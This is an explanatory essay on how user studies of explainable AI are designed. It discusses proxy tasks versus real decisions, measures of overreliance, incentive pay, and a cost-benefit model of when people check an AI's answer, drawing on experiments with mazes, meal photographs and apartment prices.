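# Proxy tasks, stakes and incentives in user studies of explainable AI

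## What a user study of explainable AI measures, and how it differs from real work

Explainable AI is research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a given output. An explanation might be highlighted words in a text, a few similar cases or a stated rule. Much of this work rests on the hope that a doctor or loan officer who can see the AI's reasons will be better able to notice when it is wrong. Researchers test this with user studies, in which people judge cases with an AI's help, some with an explanation and some without. Most participants are crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit and pay through online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, and their answers usually have very little consequence.

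In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had participants solve mazes with help from an AI. A session goes roughly like this. A worker in the United States opens the study on Prolific and practises, first alone and then with the AI, while the screen tells her whether her answers are right. In the easier version, the main part has thirty mazes, each with four exits, only one of which connects to the start. The screen shows the exit that the AI suggests and, if she is in the group that gets explanations, a highlighted line tracing the AI's route. She picks an exit and goes on to the next maze without being told whether she was right. Exactly six of the thirty suggestions are wrong, but she isn't told how accurate the AI is. She receives $4 for about twenty minutes' work. This is flat pay, which means that the amount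 does not depend on how well she performs.

The study uses no working AI. The researchers chose the errors in advance, and for each wrong suggestion they drew a path that runs through a wall, so a worker who follows the path closely enough can always catch the mistake.

### Overreliance, underreliance and what accuracy hides

On each maze the AI is right or wrong, and the worker accepts its answer or rejects it.

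| | Person accepts the AI's answer | Person rejects the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Researchers usually report each as a rate. Vasconcelos and colleagues measure overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. In a session with six wrong suggestions, accepting one raises a worker's rate by about 17 percentage points. The rate also includes agreement by chance. A person who ignores the AI and guesses among four exits will still pick its wrong exit a quarter of the time. On a yes-or-no question, guessing would produce 50% overreliance, which is one reason the researchers wanted a task with more than two answers.

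Many studies report plain accuracy instead, the share of final decisions that are correct. Accuracy lumps the two errors together. Take ten invented scans, all of which an AI has marked as clear. Seven really are clear and three show a tumour. Four readers go through them:

| Reader | Tumours passed as clear (overreliance) | Healthy patients recalled (underreliance) | AI answers accepted | Correct decisions |
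|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 4 | 7 |

All four readers score 70%, but a hospital would not regard reader A's result as the same as reader D's. Reader A sent home three people who had a tumour, while reader D found every tumour but called three healthy people back for an unnecessary second appointment.

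The example follows a general relationship that Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out for yes-or-no decisions. Final accuracy is the share of cases in which the person accepts a right answer plus the share in which the person rejects a wrong one. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a person whose final accuracy is 70% could have accepted anywhere from 40% to 100% of its answers.

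Accuracy can improve in a user study even when participants cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which makes positive results harder to trust. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the AI is right with probability *p*, and a person accepts a fraction *a* of its answers at random. Their expected accuracy is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*), which for *p* = 0.7 comes to 0.3 + 0.4*a*. Someone who accepts 70% of the answers, matching the AI's accuracy, gets 58% of the cases right, while someone who accepts all of them gets 70%. So whenever the AI is better than chance, anything that makes people accept more of its answers, such as an explanation that merely looks convincing, will raise their accuracy even if they have become no better at spotting errors.

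Vasconcelos and colleagues raise much the same doubt about earlier experiments in which the AI was more accurate than the people it was helping. In their own study, they kept the AI's accuracy close to that of people working alone. The AI was right on 80% of mazes, and people in pilot tests were right on 83.5% without help.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by how far each is from the real application.

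Application-grounded evaluation is the closest to real work. The intended users do their real task on real data, and the researcher scores them by what the work is meant to achieve. For example, doctors would diagnose a disease using a system built to help them do so, and a system that gives homework hints would be scored by how well students do on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept a shortened or partial version of the task, provided that domain experts do it. They ask researchers to use a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans would have helped.

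Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simplified task. The participants can be lay people, which makes the study cheaper and allows larger samples. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from the input and an explanation, or say how the input would have to change to change the output. Functionally grounded evaluation has no participants. The researcher computes a formal property of the model, such as how few features it uses, as a stand-in for how understandable it is. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this kind of evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model.

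They use "proxy tasks" for this last level, which involves no people. In later work on user studies, such as *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), a proxy task does have participants. It stands in for the real decision, and participants most often predict what the AI will answer. In an actual decision task, by contrast, participants make the decision that the AI is meant to support.

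Doshi-Velez and Kim allow simplified tests but hold that the claim should match the evaluation. A claim about a particular application calls for a test in that application, or at least an experiment with people on a closely related task. They acknowledge that it is still an open question which features a simplified task must keep to preserve the essence of the real one. Their candidates include time pressure and the user's expertise, but not what a participant earns by being right, though they call the list non-exhaustive.

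In the same paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that some systems need no explanation, and one of the two reasons they give is that a bad result has no significant consequences. This is awkward for low-stakes studies such as the maze task, where the worker tests explanations under the conditions in which, by their argument, explanations matter least.

### Real task, real consequence, performance pay

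User studies of explainable AI differ in at least three ways that can vary separately: whether the task is the one people would do on the job, whether the answer changes anything outside the study, and whether the participant's pay depends on how well she performs. A single scale from artificial to realistic doesn't capture these differences.

The 2020 study of proxy tasks included an experiment in which crowdworkers judged for themselves, with an AI's advice, whether the fat content of a photographed meal exceeded a given percentage. This counts as an actual decision task because people do make decisions of this kind, but the answers didn't affect anyone's diet, and workers earned a flat $5 however carefully they worked. In their fourth maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how much money a correct answer earned, so pay depended on performance, but the task was still a maze,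 and a worker's choice of exit had no consequences outside the study.

Neither experiment reproduces the stakes and incentives of much professional work. A salaried hospital radiologist earns the same this month whether or not she misses a tumour, and the harm from a miss falls mostly on the patient. Repeated errors may eventually damage her reputation or lead to her losing her job, but her pay is not calculated scan by scan.

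This is why it helps to distinguish stakes from pay. Stakes are what the decision-maker, or someone else, gains or loses depending on whether the decision is right. A bonus creates a stake, but it is small and affects only the participant. Asking a crowdworker to imagine that she is a judge or a doctor does not change her actual stake. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) point out in *Incentive-Tuning* that people on crowdsourcing platforms work chiefly for money, so payment can replace the perceived stakes of the decision as their main motive. They nevertheless hope that a well-designed incentive scheme can bridge the gap between studies and real-world decisions. An incentive scheme consists of the base pay, any bonus, the rule for awarding it and what participants are told about these. Only experiments can show whether a few cents per answer can make participants as careful as they would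 be if a patient's life were at stake.

### Where a study can depart from the job

A user study can differ from the real work it represents in its task, reward, payment rule, participants and measure. Any of these differences could produce or hide a finding.

The task determines how an explanation can help. In the mazes, a wrong route always crosses a wall, so the user can see that a bad suggestion is wrong. A highlighted region on a scan rarely gives such clear proof, and an explanation can be faulty even when the answer is right. A benefit found in mazes may therefore apply only to explanations that are easy to check.

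A study that does not reward correct answers risks a false negative. Solving or verifying a case takes time and mental work, and this effort is measured in the same unit as the reward. A worker who gains nothing by being right has little reason to make that effort. If she ignores the explanation, the study will record that explanations do not help, when it may have shown only that workers had no motive to read them.

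The payment rule, in studies that have one, is the formula that turns answers into a bonus or a penalty. Roughly half of the papers that Kaur and colleagues reviewed mention a bonus. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), the usual rule rewards the accuracy of the final decision, whether the participant relied on the AI or solved the case independently. Going by the maze figures, a worker at the pilot average would get about 25 of thirty mazes right on her own and 24 by copying every suggestion. If each right answer earned a bonus, solving them all herself would earn her one extra bonus for twenty minutes of tracing paths. She could earn more by combining her own checking with the AI's help, but the rule pays very little for independent work as such, and a larger bonus per answer also raises the return on copying.

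*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 of them used lay people or crowdworkers. The experiments had about 309 participants on average, and specialists such as radiologists are hard to recruit in such numbers. But a specialist may recognise a wrong answer without any explanation, or may see that an explanation is nonsense where a layperson finds it plausible. Specialists are also answerable for the result, which makes their review professional oversight and not just a second opinion.

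Researchers have also not agreed on what to measure. Accuracy was the most common choice, reported in 16 of the 22 studies, while 13 reported overreliance and 8 underreliance. Raees and Papangelis argue that questionnaires about trust are no substitute for these measures, because people can report high trust in a system without showing any ability to tell its good advice from its bad. When a participant would have chosen the right answer anyway and the AI suggests the same one, the four-outcome table counts this as appropriate reliance. A newer approach excludes such cases, on the grounds that nobody can tell whether the participant relied on the AI or simply agreed with it, and scores only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

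Measuring reliance more exactly requires participants to answer before they see the AI's advice, which can make the study less like real work. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants decided alone, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real jobs the AI's recommendation is on the screen from the start. People who have already committed to an answer may also stick to it.

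*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines overreliance without the table, as relying on the AI more than a rational decision-maker would. Suppose a reviewer cannot check an AI that is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Her best strategy is to accept every answer. The table gives her an overreliance rate of 100%, but under the framework she does not overrely, because a rational decision-maker in her position would do the same. The framework also splits any shortfall from the best attainable score into two losses, one from relying on the AI too much or too little overall and one from relying on it in the wrong cases. An explanation might reduce either loss without changing the other.

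## Predicting the AI's answer versus making the decision

In the most common proxy task, called forward simulation, people predict what the AI will answer. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of the field, lists thirteen studies that used this task to measure how well people understand an AI, and treats measures of reliance as a separate category. Researchers often hope that people who can predict an AI's answers will also know when to rely on it.

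### How forward simulation works

Suppose a bank's AI approves or refuses loans. A participant sees an applicant's income, debts and job, perhaps with an explanation, and predicts whether the AI will approve the loan. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) writes the correct answer as *f*(*x*), where *x* is the applicant's data and *f* is the function the AI computes. The participant's prediction is correct if it matches the AI's output, whether or not the applicant would repay the loan.

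In a decision task, the correct answer is the true one, whatever the AI outputs. If the AI refuses a loan applicant who would have repaid, "refuse" is correct in forward simulation, where participants predict the AI's output, but is overreliance in a decision task. On a yes-or-no question, the two tasks have the same correct answer when the AI is right and opposite correct answers when it is wrong.

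One common procedure measures the same people before and after they see explanations. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), participants first studied 20 reviews with a model's predictions but no explanations, then predicted its output for 10 new reviews. After a learning phase with explanations, they made another round of predictions. The researchers attribute any improvement to the explanations, but without a control group that repeats the steps and sees no explanations, some of it could come from practice. The researchers also warned participants several times to imitate the model rather than classify the reviews by their own criteria, which suggests that the task can feel unnatural.

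Other studies leave the explanation on the screen while the participant predicts the AI's answer. This tests whether she can work out the answer from the explanation, which is easier than remembering how the AI behaves and applying that to a new case.

Forward simulation directs attention to the explanation because participants must predict the AI's answer, which they can't do from their knowledge of loans alone. In a decision task, they can judge the applicant themselves or copy the AI's recommendation, both without reading the explanation. Buçinca, Lin, Gajos and Glassman expected this difference to matter because people tend to avoid mental effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues later built that idea into a model of effort and reward.

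### Twenty-four plates of food

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* reports two experiments, one in which participants predicted the AI's answer and one in which they made the decision themselves. Both used the same 24 photographs of meals, and the question was always whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 75% were correct.

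In the prediction task, participants saw the meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and then predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, they saw the meal, the AI's recommendation and an explanation, and then gave their own answer. Everyone who received explanations saw example-based ones for half the session and rule-based ones for the other half, in random order. Example-based explanations showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar, while rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. The name "rule-based" is slightly loose, because participants had to supply the rules themselves, such as that nuts and cream cheese are fatty.

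Some of the AI's mistakes were easy to see. One set of examples showed that it had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and one ingredient list included avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

The researchers recruited 200 crowdworkers for the prediction task and analysed 183, after excluding people who failed common-sense questions such as what colour the sky is. For the decision task they recruited 113 and analysed 102. Of those 102, 18 had no AI, 19 had recommendations without explanations and 65 had recommendations with explanations.

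| | Prediction task: examples | Prediction task: rules | Decision task: examples | Decision task: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Chose this AI as the one they trusted more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI or its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted the example-based AI more than the rule-based one (*p* = .02 for the ratings, .04 for the direct choice) and preferred it (*p* = .001). People who made the decision themselves trusted the rule-based AI more (*p* = .01 and .02) and preferred it (*p* = .05), but they caught more of the AI's errors when shown examples (*p* = .01).

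Every question had two possible answers, so overreliance can be calculated directly from the last row. In the decision task, people accepted 37% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw examples and 52% when they saw rules. Guessing at random would mean accepting 50%. They rejected about a fifth of its right answers (22% with examples, 19% with rules). The 15-point gap on wrong answers is large as a percentage, but it comes from only a few plates per person. If the AI made three errors in each half of the session, as it did in the prediction task, each person accepted on average a little under half a wrong answer more with rules than with examples.

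Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often people without explanations accepted wrong answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether examples made people better at catching errors or rules made them worse.

The decision task also tested whether explanations helped. People with no AI got 46% of the plates right, compared with 68% for people with recommendations alone and 74% for people who also had explanations. The *p*-value for the last improvement is .02, but this overstates the certainty because the test treats about 2,000 answers as independent. They came from 84 people, only 19 of whom had no explanation. Copying every recommendation would have scored 75%, so people with explanations did about as well, on average, as the AI alone.

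Participants preferred examples when predicting the AI's answers and rules when making decisions, but examples were better for catching errors. The usual reading of the experiment is that the preferences from the prediction task were misleading. That's true if the goal is to learn what users will prefer when they make decisions, but a designer who wanted users to catch errors would have done better to follow those preferences. The accuracy scores from the prediction task wouldn't have helped the designer choose, because participants predicted 64% of the AI's answers correctly with either kind of explanation.

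### What happened when people thought aloud

To find out why people preferred one kind of explanation over the other, the researchers brought 11 people, mostly graduate students, into a lab to do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight of the 11 preferred the example-based explanations, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. These results were similar to those from the prediction task, although the researchers had expected them to match the online decision task.

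Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made participants think harder about them, as the prediction task had done. If so, asking people to think aloud, a standard way to study how they use an AI, changes how they use it. The evidence for this is thin, because the graduate students in the lab also differed from the crowdworkers in other ways, and no similar group of students did the task silently. If the students' preferences had matched those found online exactly, eight or more of the 11 would have favoured examples only about one time in fifty. The two groups' preferences therefore probably did differ, but the comparison can't show why.

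Many of the students said that examples made errors easier to spot, but they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when shown examples, the reverse of what the crowdworkers had done. This doesn't fit the explanation well, because more attention should have helped the students notice the mistakes. Some didn't see that the main photograph differed from the four examples, and others thought it was similar enough.

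The same caution applies to a later think-aloud study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), in which 26 people predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI's help. Example-based explanations reduced overreliance and helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone, while explanations that scored the importance of each feature increased overreliance. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that thinking aloud may have made participants more engaged than usual. Most participants also had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning. Examples may help only people who put in more effort than a hurried user working silently would.

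### How much the reversal supports

The reversal in trust is probably real. The differences are small, 0.15 points in one direction and 0.24 in the other on a five-point scale. But judging roughly from the published test statistics, the combined swing of about 0.39 points has a standard error of about 0.12, and chance would seldom produce a swing that large. Buçinca and colleagues also report that they repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and found the same main results in terms of significance. They give this only one sentence, with no sample sizes or averages, so it adds some confidence, but it's hard to say how much.

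It is less clear that the change of task caused the reversal. The two experiments were separate, and they differed in other ways:

- Only participants in the prediction task saw the true fat content, so they rated their trust in the AI already knowing the right answers.
- In the decision task the explanation also stated the AI's recommendation.
- The prediction task paid $2 for about seven minutes, or roughly $17 an hour, and the decision task paid $5 for about ten minutes, or $30 an hour.

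Getting the same result in repeated experiments would make chance a less likely explanation, but these differences could still explain the result because they are part of the design.

The researchers explain their results in terms of effort. Participants in the prediction task rated the rule-based AI as more mentally demanding, at 2.94 against 2.79 out of 5. (The printed *p*-value of .0006 looks like an error, since the test statistic gives about .006.) The researchers suggest that people who had to work through the explanations preferred the easier ones, while people who could skip them avoided the harder explanations, accepted the AI's answer and perhaps took the complexity as a sign of competence. This is plausible, but they report no ratings of mental demand from the decision task, which would be the most important evidence for it.

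Their prediction task didn't quite force people to use the explanations either. The true fat content was on the screen and the AI was right on 75% of plates, so a participant could have scored 75% by ignoring every explanation and always predicting that the AI would be right. Participants averaged 64%. They may have been misled by some of the explanations, or they may have answered carelessly, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

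The decision task also gave people little reason to read the explanations, because pay was flat and their answers affected no one's diet. The experiment therefore compares a task that encourages attention to the explanations with one that neither requires nor rewards it. A dietitian responsible for a patient's meals might read the explanations in both tasks.

### Whether later studies found the same gap

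*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concluded that researchers still hadn't made clear how results on proxy tasks relate to real applications. A few experiments have measured both prediction and decisions with the same or similar explanations. In several of them, explanations improved people's understanding of an AI without improving their decisions, but none reproduced the reversal in trust.

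The closest parallel is *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), which also compared rule-based and example-based explanations. Participants without diabetes imagined being patients who chose a higher or lower dose of insulin with a system's advice. One group of 45 predicted the system's advice in new situations, and a different 45 made the dosing decision. Participants in both groups earned €20, so pay did not differ between the tasks. The prediction test came after a learning phase and showed no explanations, so participants had to rely on what they had learned.

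Rule-based explanations helped people identify which factor had determined the advice, but neither rules nor examples made people significantly better at predicting the advice itself (forward simulation). In the decision task, where the system was right two-thirds of the time, people with either kind of explanation followed its advice more often than people with none, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions. Rules therefore improved understanding without clearly improving decisions only if understanding is measured by identifying the deciding factor rather than by predicting the advice. With about 15 people in each condition, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

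Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, found a clearer split between understanding the model and making accurate decisions. They asked 112 crowdworkers whether people described in census data earned more than $100,000 a year. Showing the model's confidence in each prediction was enough to improve the accuracy of the crowdworkers' decisions. Explanations improved their understanding of the model, both self-rated and objectively measured. A study that measured only understanding would have missed that the explanations didn't improve decisions.

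The ranking of explanations also varies with the task. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, had people predict whether defendants would reoffend and identify forest cover. They tested understanding and trust calibration, which is whether people trust an AI more when trust is warranted. Papantonis and Belle report that the effect of explanations on understanding there depended heavily on how hard the task was. Chen and colleagues found example-based explanations better than feature-based ones for appropriate reliance, and they report that Wang and Yin found the opposite. Results from tasks about plates of food are therefore weak evidence for a general ranking of examples and rules.

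### When the same people predict and then decide

An older study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), has a stronger design for comparing prediction with decisions, because the same people did both. Crowdworkers estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. For each apartment, they first guessed what price the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, each paid a flat $2.50.

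Some participants saw how much the model added to the price for each feature, such as a bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions for the apartments used in the main comparisons, so any difference came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the inner workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their accuracy. The last two apartments were chosen to expose the model's weakness. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see how the model worked corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices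 gave nearly the same results.

This matters for the claim that prediction and decision tasks differ because only prediction demands attention to the model. These participants had just predicted the model's price for the same apartment, so they had already thought about the model. They were still worse at catching its error when they could see how it worked. Attending to the model may even have caused the problem by leaving less attention for the apartment. The disadvantage essentially disappeared when the researchers added text pointing out the unusual layouts. In another experiment, participants estimated every price before encountering the model, and those who saw how it worked corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had earlier.

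Chen and colleagues draw on an earlier theoretical framework that distinguishes knowing how a model reaches its answers from knowing how someone ought to reach them. A user needs both to spot an error, but forward simulation tests only the first. For example, a person may correctly predict that the model will add $350,000 for a third bathroom and still not notice that nobody would pay that much for it in a one-bedroom apartment.

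### Liking an explanation and using it well

Preferences can mislead even when the task is a real decision. In the food experiment, people accepted more of the AI's errors with the explanations they preferred. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for software that forecasts how a business process will turn out. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the forecast to change, improved task performance, but users found them less satisfying and less simple than rules.

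People's judgments of their own understanding are not a much better guide. Van der Waa and colleagues found essentially no correlation (−.007) between how well participants thought they understood the system and how well they predicted its advice. Participants' sense of whether they could tell good advice from bad was only weakly correlated with how many correct decisions they made (.146, not statistically significant). In their first apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people reported more confidence in the transparent two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature one but followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment, so it may not have been much of an effect.

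Preference is still relevant, because people may stop using a tool they dislike, and then its effect on their errors hardly matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring both whether people recover from the AI's errors and how confident and trusting they feel.

### When prediction is the real task

For some users, predicting the AI is much closer to the job. An auditor may need to know whether a lending model would treat two applicants differently if only their sex differed, and an engineer debugging a model needs to know which inputs will make it fail. The 2024 work that defined forward simulation as matching *f*(*x*) also included an audit task, in which the user judges whether a forbidden feature affects the model's output. A related task, counterfactual simulation, asks how the output would change if the input changed. A study that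 measured only the quality of loan decisions would be a misleading proxy for these users' work, because they aren't deciding whether to grant particular loans.

Forward simulation can also be defended as a first filter. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) acknowledges that success on it doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, but treats it as a minimal requirement. The paper argues that if an explanation can't help people predict an AI in a controlled setting where they have no other knowledge to go on, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

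This is a reasonable filter for explanations meant to teach people how an AI works in general. It's less convincing for explanations that only have to expose a mistake in the case at hand. Someone who sees that the AI has confused churros with fries can reject that answer without being able to predict its next one.

Many explanations don't even help people predict a model's answers. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could alter examples during training and watch how the model's predictions and explanations changed. Their later predictions were only slightly better than guessing, and explanations didn't improve them, even for simple linear models, which are usually considered easy to interpret. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) tested explanations for debugging and found no significant effect on people's ability to choose between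 models or to predict how a model would respond to changed inputs. In one comparison, the first model mostly detected cars and the second mostly detected buses and trains. People who saw an idealised "oracle" explanation mentioned the cars more often, but they weren't significantly better at choosing between the models.

Different measures of understanding can also give conflicting results. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) tested a revised version of a game-playing AI's explanations, including a list of its top five moves. Participants who saw the revised version scored better on questions about how the AI worked, but they were sometimes worse at predicting its next move. On one such move, 10 of 35 based their prediction on the list, as the design encouraged, and predicted the wrong move. Only 5 of the 34 who had the original version based their prediction on the list.

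Explanations that a language model writes about its own answers can cause a similar problem. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanation could help when it stated a criterion that the model later applied. In other cases, participants first predicted correctly with a simple rule of thumb, then changed their prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that did not affect the model's next answer.

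## How reward and effort determine whether people check the AI

People who make a decision with an AI's help can skip its explanation, and researchers can use a simple cost-benefit model to work out when reading it is worth the effort. The model also predicts that the same explanation can succeed in one study and fail in another because the researchers paid different amounts for a right answer.

### When accepting the AI's answer pays best

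The model in *When Thinking Pays Off* starts with a person who sees an AI's answer to a case. She can accept it, or she can put it aside and solve the case herself. Her best choice depends on five quantities:

- γ (gamma) is her reward if the final answer is right.
- β (beta) is her penalty if it is wrong.
- λ (lambda) is the effort cost of solving the case.
- P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is right.
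- P_H is the probability that she will be right if she solves the case herself.

Accepting takes no effort, so on average it pays P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β. Solving pays P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ. A rational person accepts when accepting pays at least as much as solving. Both expressions contain −β, which cancels, and what remains is:

P_AI × (γ + β) ≥ P_H × (γ + β) − λ

Dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

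P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If solving a task took no effort, a participant would accept the AI's answer only when the AI was at least as likely to be right as she was. Effort lowers the accuracy she requires of the AI. Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one has no penalty, and solving takes effort worth 1 cent. The required accuracy then drops by ten percentage points, so a participant who would be right 90% of the time does just as well by accepting the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time.

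The sum S = γ + β is the difference in payoff between being right and being wrong. As S grows, the threshold rises towards P_H but stays below it as long as solving the task takes any effort.

Under flat pay, S is zero, so the division by S is undefined. The inequality before that step still holds, because it reduces to 0 ≥ −λ, which is true for any effort cost λ. According to the model, a flat-paid worker who would get every case right should still accept the answers of an AI that gets every case wrong.

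The rule builds on *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), which had the different aim of training AI systems to suit the people who use them. Its version of the rule sets the reward at one unit and the penalty at one unit or more, so it doesn't cover flat pay. With a penalty of one unit and an effort cost of half a unit, a person who never makes mistakes should accept any answer in which the AI is at least 75% confident. If the penalty rises to five units, that threshold rises to about 92%.

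*When Thinking Pays Off* describes the gap between the bar and P_H as a misalignment, because it leads people to accept answers from an AI that is less accurate than they are. Whether that is a fault depends on whose gains and losses S includes. If S covers everything that depends on the answer, accepting may be a sensible way to save effort, as when a clerk would need ten minutes to avoid a one-cent error. It becomes a problem when most of the loss falls on someone else, such as a patient, because the rule includes only what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose.

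### The same explanation at three levels of pay

The accept-or-solve rule has no place for an explanation. One way to add it is to give the person a third option, which is to check the AI's answer by means of the explanation. Checking has its own accuracy and its own effort cost. Take some invented numbers:

- Accepting the AI's answer gives 70% accuracy and takes no effort.
- Solving the case alone gives 90% accuracy and takes 10 cents' worth of effort.
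- Checking through the explanation gives 90% accuracy and takes 2 cents' worth of effort.

Compared with accepting the AI's answer, checking it or solving the task without it raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × S. So checking is better than accepting when S is above 10 cents, but solving the task alone is better than accepting only when S is above 50 cents. Suppose three research teams run the same experiment and differ only in what they pay.

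| S | Without the explanation | With the explanation | What the team would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | Accepts, 70% correct | Accepts, 70% correct | The explanation does nothing |
| 25 cents | Accepts, 70% correct | Checks, 90% correct | The explanation raises accuracy by 20 points |
| 100 cents | Solves alone, 90% correct | Checks, 90% correct | The explanation saves effort but doesn't raise accuracy |

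Participants in the 100-cent study used the explanation on every case, while those in the 5-cent study ignored it. If the 100-cent team measured only accuracy, however, it would report the same null result as the 5-cent team.

The explanation raises accuracy only when S is between 10 and 50 cents. The width of that range is the effort the explanation saves divided by the accuracy gained, here 8 cents divided by 0.2, or 40 cents. A harder task widens the range. If solving alone took 30 cents' worth of effort, the explanation would raise accuracy at any S from 10 to 150 cents. An explanation that is hard to follow narrows the range. If checking took 9 cents' worth of effort, the range would shrink to between 45 and 50 cents. And if checking leaves people no more accurate than accepting the AI's answer, as it might when an explanation looks equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong,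 no amount of pay makes checking worthwhile.

Real participants wouldn't all switch at exactly 10 cents, because they differ in skill and patience and don't always choose what pays best. Bansal and colleagues suggest allowing for this by letting the user accept with a probability below one even when the rule favours accepting. The sharp boundaries in the example would then become gradual slopes.

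### Changing the effort in a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues used their mazes to test the effort part of a very similar model. They predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance more on harder tasks, and that easier explanations would reduce it more than harder ones. The three experiments that measured this paid participants a flat rate.

The first study had 340 participants. Half saw only the AI's suggestion, and half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 cells, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Within each half, 85 people did a mixture of easy and medium mazes, and the other 85 did only hard ones. The hard mazes took longer, so people in the hard group did fifteen mazes instead of thirty. The AI was right 80% of the time, so each person in that group saw only three wrong suggestions.

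The second experiment added 170 people, whose explanations listed the AI's route in words ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze. The comparison group was the highlight group from the first experiment. The third experiment added 31 people, who worked on hard mazes with explanations that made errors more obvious. Sixteen saw a highlighted route that stopped where the AI had gone through a wall, and the other fifteen saw the route turn blue at that point.

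| Comparison | Difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medium minus easy mazes, no explanation | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| No explanation minus highlight, easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation minus highlight, medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation minus highlight, hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written route minus highlight, medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written route minus highlight, hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
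| No explanation minus route that stops, hard | 3.34 | 1.31 to 5.36 |
| Highlight minus route that stops, hard | 1.48 | −0.49 to 3.60 |
| Highlight minus route that turns blue, hard | 39.8 | 3.8 to 152.0 |

Vasconcelos and colleagues don't state the unit, but it can't be percentage points, because one interval runs past 150. The numbers fit log-odds, where 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 5.7 times as high without the highlighted route. If a person had a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer on a hard maze without an explanation, the highlight would lower it to about 15%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 29%. This large effect appeared again in the researchers' later experiment with bonuses.

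The evidence that explanations help more on harder tasks is weaker. The researchers count the easy mazes as a confirmed case of no difference, but their interval is wide enough to include the estimate for hard mazes. Judging roughly from the published intervals, the two effects differ by about 1.6, with an interval of around −0.6 to 3.7, so explanations may well help more on hard mazes, but these data don't establish it. The researchers also predicted a reduction on medium mazes and didn't find a clear one.

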